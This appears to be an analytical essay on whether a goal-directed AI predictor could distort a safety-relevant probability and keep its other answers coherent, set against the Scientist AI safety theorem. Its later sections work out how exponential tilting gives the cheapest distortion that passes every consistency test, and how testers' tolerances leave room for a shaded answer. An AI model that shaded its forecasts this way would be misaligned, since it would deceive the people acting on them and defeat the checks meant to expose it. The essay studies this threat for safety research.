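# The cost to a goal-directed predictor of keeping its distorted answers consistent

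## What it means to distort one answer and keep the rest consistent

A predictor is a trained model that takes a question and a context and returns a probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecaster mathematically, as a function from yes-or-no questions to numbers between 0 and 1. People act on these probabilities. An engineer who hears that an accident has an 8% chance may keep running a plant that they would shut down at 14%. So a predictor with a goal of its own could pursue that goal just by answering questions, if it slightly distorted a probability when a decision depended on it.

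The possibility that a predictor would distort an answer to serve a goal matters most for designs that try to rule out such goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without having goals for what happens in it. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's proposed action would do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They grant that even a system that only answers questions affects the world through its users' decisions, so a system with a hidden goal could use its answers to pursue that goal.

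Contradictions might reveal such a goal. Many of a predictor's answers are linked, meaning that they constrain one another through logic or the laws of probability. If the predictor distorts only one linked answer, a tester who asks for the others can notice that they are inconsistent with it. The harder it is for the predictor to change the other answers to match, the more reassuring this is.

### Honest answers, distorted answers and coherent ones

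The natural standard for judging a distorted answer is the honest posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data alone. This is also the training target in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the later and more formal statement of the Scientist AI design. The design starts with a prior, P₀, which assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, and conditions it on a fixed dataset D. The honest answer to question y in context x is then P₀(y | x, D). "Honest" here means only that nobody chose the number for its effects, so the answer can still be badly wrong if the data are thin or the prior is poor.

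Real predictors approximate this target with limited computation, so even a predictor's best estimate will differ somewhat from the honest posterior. A distortion is a departure from that estimate that serves a goal. If the honest posterior is 0.14, a predictor that returns 0.12 because its approximation is crude has made an error. A predictor whose best estimate is 0.14 but that returns 0.08 to keep a plant open has distorted its answer, which makes it a distorter. Errors and distortions can look much the same from outside.

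The Scientist AI predictor is also stateless, meaning its answer depends only on the current query. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues describes a "fresh instance" for each query, so that two identical calls give the same result. A human liar can remember the last answer and fit the next one to it, but a stateless predictor that distorts its answers has no such record. Whatever keeps its answers consistent must already be part of the function before the tester picks a question. The predictor can still use a history of earlier queries if the current query's context contains one.

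A set of answers is coherent when a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether language models' answers from independent conversations fit one distribution, and also applies a weaker test to answers within one chat. The test across conversations is the relevant one for a stateless predictor. A predictor's answers are incoherent exactly when there is a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets at its own prices on which it loses overall whatever happens.

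Coherence is a weaker property than accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster answering 50% to everything passes their checks for negation, paraphrase and the law of total probability. It would fail their check on conditional probability, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the checks it adjusted for, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

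### A faulty valve

Take a valve in a chemical plant. The honest posterior gives it probability 0.2 of being faulty. An accident has probability 0.5 if the valve is faulty and 0.05 if it is sound. These three numbers settle everything else one can ask about the fault and the accident. The law of total probability, which splits an event into cases and weights each case by its probability, gives the accident a probability of

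0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault once an accident has happened: 0.10 / 0.14 = 0.714.

Now suppose that the managers shut the plant whenever the accident probability exceeds 0.10, and that the predictor has a goal that is served by keeping the plant running. It returns 0.08 for the accident and leaves the other four answers alone. The answers now violate the law of total probability, because the three answers about the valve still imply an accident probability of 0.14. They also violate Bayes' rule. The probability of a fault and an accident together should be the same whether it is calculated from the probability of a fault or from the probability of an accident, but 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.10, while 0.08 × 0.714 is 0.057. Using 0.08 in Bayes' rule gives a probability of a fault given an accident of 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25, which is impossible because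 a probability can't exceed 1.

A bettor can make a Dutch book against the predictor. At the predictor's prices, a ticket that pays 1 if there is an accident costs 0.08, and a ticket that pays 1 if there is an accident with a faulty valve sells for 0.10. The bettor buys the first ticket and sells the second, which gains him 0.02. Whenever he has to pay out on the ticket he sold, the ticket he bought pays him the same amount.

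The distorter can close this gap in more than one way. It can lower f, the probability of a valve fault. Solving 0.5f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.08 gives f = 0.067, and the probability of a fault given an accident then has to fall to 0.417. Or it can leave the probability of a fault at 0.2 and lower a, the probability of an accident given a fault. Solving 0.2a + 0.04 = 0.08 gives a = 0.2, and the probability of a fault given an accident becomes 0.5.

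| Answer | Honest | Only the accident shaded | Repair: lower the fault | Repair: lower the accident given a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Accident, if faulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Accident, if sound | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accident | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Fault, given an accident | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.417 | 0.5 |
| Coherent? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

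The distorter cannot reach 0.08 by changing only the accident rate for sound valves, because faulty valves alone contribute 0.10 to the accident probability, so the rate for sound valves would have to be negative. But it can combine changes, using any fault probability f and accident rates a and b (for faulty and sound valves) that satisfy fa + (1 − f)b = 0.08. The possible choices form a surface and include a repair that reweights all the possibilities at once.

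Either repaired set of answers is exactly what an honest predictor with somewhat different beliefs would give. A fully coherent distortion therefore passes every consistency test, however many questions the tester asks and however little error the tester allows, because these tests only check whether some probability distribution fits the answers. To catch the distorter, the tester would need evidence from outside the answers, such as an inspection of the valves. The remaining question about consistency is what a distorter must do to make its answers coherent, or close enough to coherent that nobody notices.

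### How much contradiction a tester forgives

No working predictor is exactly coherent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that, in practice, their own predictor will never exactly represent a consistent distribution. Language models receive no explicit training to keep their probabilities globally coherent, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly finds little exact coherence in them and treats approximate coherence as the useful notion. A tester therefore needs a numerical tolerance, the largest contradiction that he or she will attribute to ordinary error. Leaked incoherence is a contradiction that a distortion causes, that exceeds this tolerance, and that a tester could find.

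Paleka and colleagues set a fairly generous tolerance, based on the profit a bettor could guarantee against the forecaster. A check fails when that profit reaches 0.01, roughly the profit available when a forecaster assigns 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. Suppose the valve's distorter returns 0.08 for an accident and leaves "no accident" at its honest 0.86. The two sum to 0.94 instead of 1, but the formula for this check gives a guaranteed profit of about 0.0094, so the pair passes. The distortion is big enough to keep the plant open, yet the distorter would not need to change its other answer to pass this one check.

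Potash (2026) measured ordinary error more recently in *Latent Coherence*, running what is in effect the valve test on seven frontier models. Potash asked each model for the probability of an event, of each state of a hidden cause, and of the event given each state, using separate calls so that no answer could influence another. The gap between the direct answer and the probability calculated from the other answers is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For the two most coherent models, it was about 2 percentage points.

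On this scale, the valve example's contradiction between 0.08 and 0.14 is a gap of 0.63. If a tester tolerated gaps of up to 0.08, the distorter could lower the accident's reported probability from 0.14 to about 0.131 without changing any other answer. With a tolerance of 0.37, it could lower the probability to 0.101, still just above the managers' limit.

Averages make the tester's job look easier than it is, though. Claude Haiku 5.5 had gaps above 0.5 on 32 of 130 instances, so a gap of 0.63 from a predictor of similar ability would hardly stand out, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol had only two such gaps. The size of the gap also depends on the kind of question. On the simpler synthetic items that stated every number, as the valve example does, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The large gaps came where a model had to turn words like "usually" into numbers or judge a claim made of several parts.

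Some of this error is noise that the tester can remove. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings and separated the part of the gap that changed with the wording from the part that persisted. Four of the seven models had a detectable persistent part, and in each of them it mostly varied from item to item instead of leaning one way. This makes distortions harder to detect, because a distortion aimed at a single question would presumably also survive rewording and be confined to one item, so a uniform correction would not remove it.

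A contradiction is also poor evidence of motive. In every model, larger gaps between answers went with larger errors against the known right answer. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but these were ordinary errors in models that nobody had accused of distorting their answers. A tester also can't tell from the gap which answer was distorted. When the models contradicted themselves badly, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the answer assembled from the parts was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the valve's case, a tester who sees both 0.08 and 0.14 might just as well conclude that the predictor overrates the fault.

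Ordinary error seems to be shrinking. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded their threshold for inconsistency on more than half of its negation checks, which are among the simplest consistency checks. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2026 figures, but if the trend is real, a distorter can rely less and less on testers excusing its inconsistencies as ordinary error.

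### Five costs that discussions run together

The usual arguments combine several ways the repair could burden a bounded distorter, one with limited computation and memory. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that a theory of the world containing a hidden agenda needs a longer description, and that ten extra bits would cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. They add that any planning the agenda requires would use some of the predictor's limited computation and so make its predictions less precise somewhere else. This passage involves memory, computation, accuracy and the probability that such a distorter arises at all. Each of these burdens may be real, but one can be large while the others are small, so proving that one is large tells us little about the rest.

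Either the training process or the predictor itself has to find a consistent alternative. For the valve, this means solving one equation. With thousands of linked answers, the search could be hard, or it could stay easy if some method always works.

A stateless distorter keeps no record between queries, so it must either hold the alternative in its trained parameters or work it out again from each query. The alternative might be as small as one changed number, 0.067 in place of 0.2, with a rule for when to use it, or as large as a second model of the world. The distorter presumably also needs the honest 0.2 in some form, because a predictor whose actual estimate was 0.067 would be mistaken rather than distorting its answer.

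The predictor must also compute each answer from the alternative. In the valve example this takes no extra work, since 0.417 comes from the same arithmetic as 0.714 with a different input. In general, exact probabilistic inference is intractable even for an honest predictor, because it requires summing over everything the question leaves unstated. The distorting predictor's total computation therefore has to be compared with an honest predictor's to show how much work the distortion adds.

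The two repairs differ in accuracy. If the plant inspects a hundred such valves and finds twenty faulty, a predictor that gave each a 0.067 chance of being faulty looks inaccurate. Lowering the probability of an accident given a fault leaves the fault answer right and puts the error where there are fewer records. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened, measures the difference. If inspectors record both faults and accidents, lowering the fault probability adds an average loss of 0.096 per valve, and lowering the accident probability given a fault adds 0.045. If they record only faults, the second figure drops to zero.

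The last cost is the improbability of training producing the distorter, which the 2026 safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues bounds. It depends on the training process and need not rise or fall with the other four costs. A distortion could take one line to write down and still never arise, or need a lot of computation and arise anyway because training happened to favour it. A saboteur who built a distorter directly could ignore this cost, but would still face those of search, storage, computation and accuracy.

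### Three views of the price

Bengio and colleagues hold that a dangerous distortion has to change many answers in a coordinated pattern, and that such patterns are hard to sustain and rare among the predictors that training might produce. A competing view is that the distorter needs only a shared shift, in which it changes one underlying belief and derives every answer from it, so that staying coherent is little harder than answering honestly. Others would say that a distorter doesn't need full coherence, because a local patch, which alters one answer and at most a few closely linked ones, can keep any remaining contradiction within the tester's tolerance or away from the questions the tester thinks to ask.

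## The view that coordinated distortion is rare and costly

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, the nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, have made the fullest case that coordinated distortion is rare. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that pursuing a persistent goal in a complex world requires many coordinated choices, each adapted to circumstances, and that a randomly initialised network is very unlikely to make them by chance.

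*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. Suppose that about one move in a hundred is good and that a player needs about a hundred good moves to win. A player who moves at random then wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The negative logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits, is the length of the description needed to pick out the winning strategies, and Bengio proposes it as a measure of agency. The share of all predictors that pursue a hard goal shrinks exponentially as this score rises, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

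The argument must also show that training does not select for coordinated distortion, because rarity alone does not rule it out. Programs that play Go well are just as rare among random strategies, but training reliably produces them because it rewards winning. Bengio and colleagues (2026) combine the two parts of the argument in a theorem based on three claims: serious harm requires many matching errors, predictors that make those errors are rare at every level of accuracy, and training does not favour them.

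### Many false judgments that fit together

The Scientist AI design uses the predictor to check its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit set by the designers. This definition uses probabilities from the honest posterior, so it excludes hazards that the data give no reason to expect.

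Bengio and colleagues consider harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, such as an AI system escaping human oversight or gathering resources for itself. To get a plan for such harm past the guardrail, the predictor would have to judge many dangerous answers safe, across many queries or users. Each false judgment would have to agree with the others and with whatever cover story explains them.

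Their example is a mental health chatbot that uses the predictor as its guardrail. Suppose that severely harming 100 initially healthy users would require the guardrail to wrongly accept 100 conversational turns for each user, or 10,000 false judgments in total. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given false judgment, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

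This restricts the argument to harms that need many errors. The distorter in the valve example needs only one error, because a single answer of 0.08 keeps the plant open. If the harm in question were an accident at that plant, the theorem would still hold, but there would be much less reason to think dangerous predictors are rare.

### Rare at every level of loss

A random predictor is harmless mostly because it is incompetent, and nobody would deploy it, so the useful comparison is among predictors that are about equally good. Bengio and colleagues compare predictors by the training objective J, which is zero for the honest posterior and positive for every other predictor. They divide the range of J into narrow intervals of equal width. A loss band is the set of predictors whose J falls in one interval.

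They then define two quantities. R_shell is the dangerous fraction: take the distribution of predictors at random initialisation, find the share of dangerous ones within each loss band, and keep the largest share. C_bad is the enrichment factor, a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within any band. The theorem holds that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

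The total probability of a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that training has reached the band times the dangerous share within it. By the definition of C_bad, the dangerous share within each band is at most C_bad times its value at initialisation, which is at most R_shell by the definition of R_shell. Each term is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell times the probability of being in that band. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the total is at most C_bad × R_shell.

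Suppose, for example, that training ends in a low-loss band with probability 0.7 and in a middle band with probability 0.3. At initialisation, the share of dangerous predictors was one in a million in the low band and three in a million in the middle band, and training multiplies each share by at most 10. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most 0.7 × 10 × 0.000001 + 0.3 × 10 × 0.000003, which is 0.000016. The theorem gives a slightly looser bound of 0.00003 because it applies the worst band's share to every band. Training can raise this bound only by increasing the dangerous share within a band, not by moving predictors between bands.

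The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so the strength of its bound depends on how small R_shell and C_bad are. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If R_shell were 10^−20 and training could multiply the dangerous share by 10^20, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

Nor has anyone shown that R_shell is as small as some descriptions suggest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper came out, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could do only with incredible luck. But the theorem requires dangerous networks to be rare at each fixed level of loss, including among low-loss networks, which already predict well. Bengio and colleagues recognise this. Nobody can check it by drawing networks at random, because practically none would have low loss. They suggest borrowing methods from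 statistical physics for sampling rare states, and having testers search for dangerous predictors at the levels of loss where training ends up. Such a search could refute the claim that R_shell is small if it found many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

### No signal towards harm

Training would raise the share of dangerous predictors if it rewarded predictors for what happened after people acted on their answers. Under the design, the objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep may not depend on the consequences of deploying the predictor. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but a version's score does not depend on whether its answers would bring about a preferred outcome.

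Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance and define it as a symmetry. If someone relabels future events without changing the past or any prior probabilities, training must treat the relabelled predictor exactly as it treated the original. An objective that rewarded a predictor for bringing about one of two equally probable events would violate this symmetry, because swapping the events would change the score.

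One of their examples is a number that moves a step left or right at random. The published forecast sets the probability of a step to the right, anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Swapping left and right is a permitted relabelling, and a predictor that respects this symmetry must push left at −5 as hard as it pushes right at 5. It therefore can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point, since that would mean pushing right in both places. It could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the symmetry protects against only some targets.

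The design applies this symmetry to training rather than to each predictor, because a partly trained predictor will break it through ordinary lopsided errors. The requirement removes any direct training pressure towards harm, but training might still favour dangerous predictors if they happened to share some other property that it favours.

### How small the numbers could be

An appendix to the paper describes rarity geometrically, representing a predictor's departure from the honest posterior as a vector in a space of d dimensions, roughly one per query. Predictors in the same loss band have vectors of about the same length, so the tips lie roughly on a sphere. The harm-coordination dimension, m, is the effective number of independent harm-relevant deviations that must occur together.

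The isotropic lemma covers the simplest case, in which the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, the harm-relevant dimensions then contain a share m/d of the arrow's squared length. The probability that they contain a larger share v is at most

exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v ln(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m/d)).

If 100 of 1,000,000 dimensions are harm-relevant, their average share of the squared deviation is 0.01%. If the harm requires a share of 1%, a hundred times the average, then D = 0.01 × ln 100 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.0461 − 0.0099 = 0.0362. Multiplying by 500,000 gives an exponent of about 18,100, so at most a fraction e^−18,100, or about 10^−7,860, of the predictors in the band are dangerous.

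The size of this number comes from the million dimensions, not from the difficulty of making errors agree. If the number of harm-relevant dimensions rises from 100 to 1,000 and the required share stays at 1%, more errors have to occur together, yet the bound weakens to about e^−7,030. The lemma is about how unlikely a predictor's errors are to concentrate in a few dimensions. It gives good reason to doubt that random error will produce a dangerous predictor, but it doesn't address the cost of keeping distorted answers consistent.

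Bengio and colleagues add three corrections for a real training run. The first is for random initialisation, which may favour harmful patterns more than an even spread over the band would. They point out that designers could counter this by starting predictions near 50%, far from the confident "safe" that a harmful plan needs. The second is for the possibility that there are many harmful patterns. The third, a feature-localization term, is for the possibility that training favours dangerous predictors by coincidence. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which knowing something the optimiser responds to, such as gradient size or loss curvature, could raise the probability that a predictor is dangerous.

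They expect the corrections for multiple patterns and for coincidence to grow with the harm-coordination dimension, not with the size of the whole space. If so, the corrections hardly matter here. Even if all three together came to 1,000, ten times the harm-coordination dimension, the bound would only weaken from e^−18,100 to e^−17,100. They also propose testing whether features like these predict which predictors are dangerous among those with similar loss.

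### Why accuracy and safety should pull together

Bengio and colleagues argue that the constraints that make their predictor accurate also discourage coordinated deception. A false answer has to coexist with paraphrases, measurements and logical consequences that contradict it, and the training objective penalises the contradictions. Their argument addresses the common worry that a more capable system will be better at deceiving people.

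In the mechanism they have in mind, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements in plain language, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them and combines these into its answer. If the predictor gave the valve an honest 0.2 chance of being faulty, with honest accident rates, but then put the probability of an accident at 0.08, its reasons wouldn't support its conclusion, and the objective would penalise the mismatch. The predictor could distort the reasons too, but it would then have more false answers to maintain, in statements that people can read. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise expect explicit causal reasoning to make goals harder to hide.

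The objective penalises coherent distortions as well as contradictions, because it is zero only for the honest posterior. The repaired valve answers, which put the fault probability at 0.067, pass every consistency test but still have a positive loss. In principle, training can therefore discourage distortions that no questioning would reveal. However, Bengio and colleagues state this as a requirement on the objective and leave open how to build one that meets it when the posterior is too complex to compute.

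Coordination can add much more loss under such an objective. Suppose the objective scores each answer separately, by the expected logarithmic loss it adds over the honest answer. Returning 0.08 for the accident and leaving the other answers alone adds 0.020. Changing the fault probability to remove the contradiction adds another 0.096 for the fault and 0.181 for the fault given an accident. If training weights the questions equally, the coherent distortion adds about fifteen times as much loss as the incoherent one. This supports the view that coordination is costly. It also means that the distortion with the least loss leaves the contradiction in place, unless the objective penalises contradictions separately and heavily enough to reverse the order.

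Both penalties may still be tiny, because the objective averages over a vast number of queries. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety-relevant queries a non-negligible weight. If that weight is 1%, and a predictor distorts its answers to one in a thousand of these queries at an added loss of 0.1 each, its total loss rises by only 0.000001. Bengio and colleagues accept that localised deviations like this can fit within a loss band, but argue that only a small subset of them would jointly support a harmful plan. The penalty alone therefore can't exclude a selective distorter, and the argument depends on coordinated distortion being rare.

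### When many errors have one cause

The lemma's figure depends on errors being equally likely to point in any direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may fail because some directions may be flat, meaning that answers can change a lot along them while the loss barely rises. A loss band stretches further in those directions and contains more predictors that deviate along them. If harmful deviations lie along flat directions, dangerous predictors are more common than the lemma implies.

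Moderate assumptions are enough to overturn the worked figure. Suppose the loss rises a hundred times more slowly in the 100 harm-relevant dimensions than in the rest. The band then extends ten times as far in those dimensions, and a typical predictor has about 1% of its squared deviation there, which is the amount the harm requires. The exponent falls from 18,100 to roughly zero. Flatness might also enlarge the feature-localization term, since an optimiser can respond to curvature.

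The paper replies that dangerous predictors can also be even rarer than the lemma suggests, if the objective strongly penalises the directions that harm requires. The theorem therefore requires only that harmful deviations affect the loss and don't line up with the flattest directions, not that all directions be alike. This is a reasonable way to state the condition, but whether a trained network meets it has to be tested, and the paper reports no measurements.

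Errors that share a cause raise a similar problem. The figure of 10^−20,000 for the chatbot assumes that 10,000 false judgments are independent errors, each with probability 0.01. Bengio and colleagues call the input of 0.01 illustrative and state that the theorem "does not assume independence", since R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that show the whole pattern, however its errors are related. The theorem therefore holds even when errors are correlated, but multiplying the probabilities gives evidence about R_shell only if the errors are close to independent. If one predictor in a billion within some band had a single internal fault that made it judge every manipulative reply harmless, as a shared shift might, then R_shell would be at least 10^−9.

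There is some reason to expect related errors, because a network computes all its answers from the same parameters. The geometric argument gives the space about as many dimensions as there are queries, as if each answer could vary independently, but a network with a billion parameters can't vary a trillion answers independently. A billion dimensions would still be enough for the lemma, but only if the harmful deviations weren't among those the network can easily produce.

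Bengio and colleagues discuss one possible common cause, a malicious process hidden in the network's weights. They distinguish it from a case in which the honest posterior attributes the data to a malicious agent. People could discover that explanation by querying the predictor, and it would make the guardrail more cautious, because anyone who believes in a malicious agent expects harm from it. A hidden process would instead make the predictor depart from the honest posterior. They reply that it could not work through explanations that people audit, that the objective penalises the departure, and that the analysis of rarity and enrichment covers whatever remains. In relying on that analysis they assume what is in dispute, since the worry is that a hidden process might make the harmful pattern less rare than they suppose.

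Drift in meaning is another possible source of coordinated distortion. If a predictor came to read "harm" too narrowly, all its judgments about harm would shift together. The paper argues that only drift toward the harmful outcome is dangerous, and that such drift would usually conflict with paraphrases and logical consequences. Where the meaning is uncertain, the predictor should report the uncertainty, and the guardrail should then withhold more. Bengio sounded less sure in his talk. When someone asked which part of the programme might be hardest, he named this drift and said he couldn't completely rule it out, although he had arguments against it and thought evaluations could be used to detect it.

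### What would have to be checked

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on an online forum, raises a more general difficulty with an earlier theorem of Bengio's. The theorem bounds the probability of harm if the system's set of theories includes the true one. The critique objects that verifying this condition amounts to verifying that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which the theorem was supposed to establish.

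The same question applies to C_bad. It compares the dangerous share after training with the share before, and someone who could measure the share after training wouldn't need the theorem. One can still argue from the way training works, as the consequence invariance argument does, that C_bad is small without measuring it. Confidence in the bound then can't exceed confidence in that argument. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that adding noise to training helps to secure the guarantee, but the later paper leaves the effect of noise on C_bad for theoretical and empirical study.

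Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the honest posterior, and deploying it behind the guardrail should become as safe as deploying the honest posterior. The argument requires no assumption about enrichment, but it does require the predictor to converge. It also requires the honest posterior to be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, which doesn't follow from each answer being acceptable on its own. Because the argument applies only in the limit, it can't rule out a dangerous predictor at the point where training stops.

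The argument also assumes training from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that finetuning an existing model with the new objective might work in practice but would lose the guarantee. The starting distribution would then consist of models already trained on human text, and possibly with reinforcement learning, and the argument would not show that the dangerous share of them was small.

The Explainer's statements also don't reveal everything the network has learned. Bengio and colleagues concede that they only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. A goal-directed process inside the network might give generally coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They maintain that the theorem covers this case because such a process would still have to sustain a coordinated pattern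 of deviations. The case against a hidden distorter therefore again depends on how rare that pattern is, given everything that could produce it.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem limits only how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, and none of its terms measures computation or memory. The chance of training producing one could be one in 10^7,860, and that predictor could still answer every linked question as quickly as an honest one.

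## The view that one change of belief makes every distorted answer consistent

In a shared shift, every distorted answer follows from one changed belief. The predictor would not need a second model of the world, because its honest model with altered weights would be enough.

### Reweighting the possible worlds

The standard method for making such a shared shift is exponential tilting. Call a complete description of how things might be a world, and let P(w) be the honest posterior probability of world w. Let f(w) measure how far that world has some favoured feature. It could be the number of people injured, or simply 1 for a world with an accident and 0 for a world without one. The tilt multiplies each world's probability by e to the power βf(w), then divides by the new total, Z, so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

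Q(w) = P(w) × e^(βf(w)) / Z.

A positive β makes worlds with the feature more probable, and a negative β makes them less so. Q is a probability distribution, so all answers calculated from it are coherent.

The valve example has four worlds: an accident with a faulty valve (0.10), an accident with a sound valve (0.04), a faulty valve without an accident (0.10), and neither (0.76). To lower the probability of an accident to 0.08, the distorter sets β to about −0.63, so e^β is 0.534. Multiplying the two accident worlds by 0.534 lowers the total to 0.935. Dividing all four probabilities by 0.935 gives 0.057, 0.023, 0.107 and 0.813. The accident then has probability 0.057 + 0.023 = 0.08, and the fault has probability 0.057 + 0.107 = 0.164.

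| Answer | Honest | Lower the fault | Lower the accident given a fault | Tilt on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.2 | 0.164 |
| Accident | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Accident, if faulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.348 |
| Accident, if sound | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.027 |
| Fault, given an accident | 0.714 | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.714 |
| Fault, given no accident | 0.116 | 0.036 | 0.174 | 0.116 |
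| Relative entropy from honest (nats) | 0 | 0.071 | 0.039 | 0.017 |

The tilt changes four of the six answers, but by less than the other repairs change theirs. Probabilities conditional on the accident stay the same, so an engineer who asks what probably caused an accident gets the honest answer.

A stateless predictor can use the tilt because it lowers the log-odds of an accident by 0.63 in every context, whether the query describes the valve as faulty, as sound or not at all. The predictor can therefore apply the same shift to each query separately, and its answers will still agree with one another.

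### Jeffrey's rule and the smallest change

For a yes-or-no feature, the tilt is the same thing as Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for people whose confidence in something changes without their becoming certain of it. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) sets out the definition. Take some events of which exactly one must happen, and give them new probabilities. Jeffrey's rule produces the only distribution that matches the new probabilities and leaves every probability conditional on those events unchanged. In the valve example, the new probability of any statement x is

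0.08 × P(x | accident) + 0.92 × P(x | no accident).

For the fault, this is 0.08 × 0.714 + 0.92 × 0.116 = 0.164, as before. The two methods agree because the tilt multiplies the probability of every accident world by the same number, so the relative probabilities of those worlds don't change. The same is true of the worlds without an accident. The methods would disagree if the tilt depended on a graded feature, such as the number of people injured, because the worst accidents would then lose a larger share of their probability than minor ones.

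A distorter could fix either the final probability or the strength of the push. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) contrasts Jeffrey's rule, which sets a probability to a new value, with computer scientist Judea Pearl's rule, which multiplies in evidence of a given strength. The choice hardly matters with one valve. But if the distorter applied the same β of −0.63 to many plants, it would prevent closure only at those with an honest accident probability between 0.10 and about 0.17. A plant with an honest probability of 0.20 would be reported at 0.118 and still close.

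Relative entropy measures the size of the change. It is the sum, over all worlds, of Q(w) × ln(Q(w)/P(w)), expressed in nats, and it is zero only when Q and P are identical. In finance, Meucci (2010) uses it in *Fully Flexible Views* to measure how distorted one distribution is relative to another.

The tilt is the smallest change that reaches the target. The relative entropy of any distribution Q from P splits into three parts. One comes from the accident's new probability, another from changes among the accident worlds, and the last from changes among the worlds without an accident. The target fixes the first part at

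0.08 × ln(0.08/0.14) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.86) = 0.017 nats.

The other two parts can't be negative, and they are zero exactly when the conditional probabilities don't change. Jeffrey's rule leaves all of them unchanged, so its KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.017 nats, and every other way of reaching 0.08 has a larger divergence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves the general result that, among all distributions that give a feature a chosen average, the tilted one is the unique closest to the original.

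When relative entropy is used as a proxy for the risk of exposure, its direction matters. *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) derives ordinary conditioning from the same minimisation by replacing the target average with a rule that excludes some worlds. A distorter that excluded accidents in this way would move only 0.151 nats from the honest posterior, but its logarithmic loss would be infinite at the first accident. The average logarithmic loss is the relative entropy in the other direction, from the tilted distribution to the honest one, which is 0.020 nats for the valve.

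The tilt adds much less loss than the 0.096 and 0.045 that the two earlier repairs add when inspectors record both faults and accidents, and no coherent set of answers with the accident at 0.08 can add less. The tilt also weakens the finding that coherence multiplies the loss from a distortion by fifteen, because it adds only about four times as much loss as the bare contradiction when an objective scores the same five answers separately.

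There is some dispute over whether minimising relative entropy is a sound way to update beliefs. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, discuss the Judy Benjamin problem, in which a soldier is lost in territory that is half Red and half Blue. She hears by radio only that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. Minimising relative entropy makes her more confident that she is in Blue territory, although the message was only about where she would be within Red territory. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) argues that Jeffrey's rule rests on preserving conditional probabilities, and that its natural generalisation need not minimise relative entropy.

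These objections apply to the method as a way of finding the truth, and a distorter has other aims. But they also show that the smallest change can have side effects. If the distorter set the accident probability for faulty valves to 0.2 and otherwise changed its beliefs as little as possible, the fault probability would also fall, from 0.2 to 0.171.

### Reweighting a stored sample

Many forecasting programs represent beliefs as a large sample of weighted simulated worlds. To find the probability of a fault, such a program adds up the weights of the worlds that contain one. A tilt changes only these weights.

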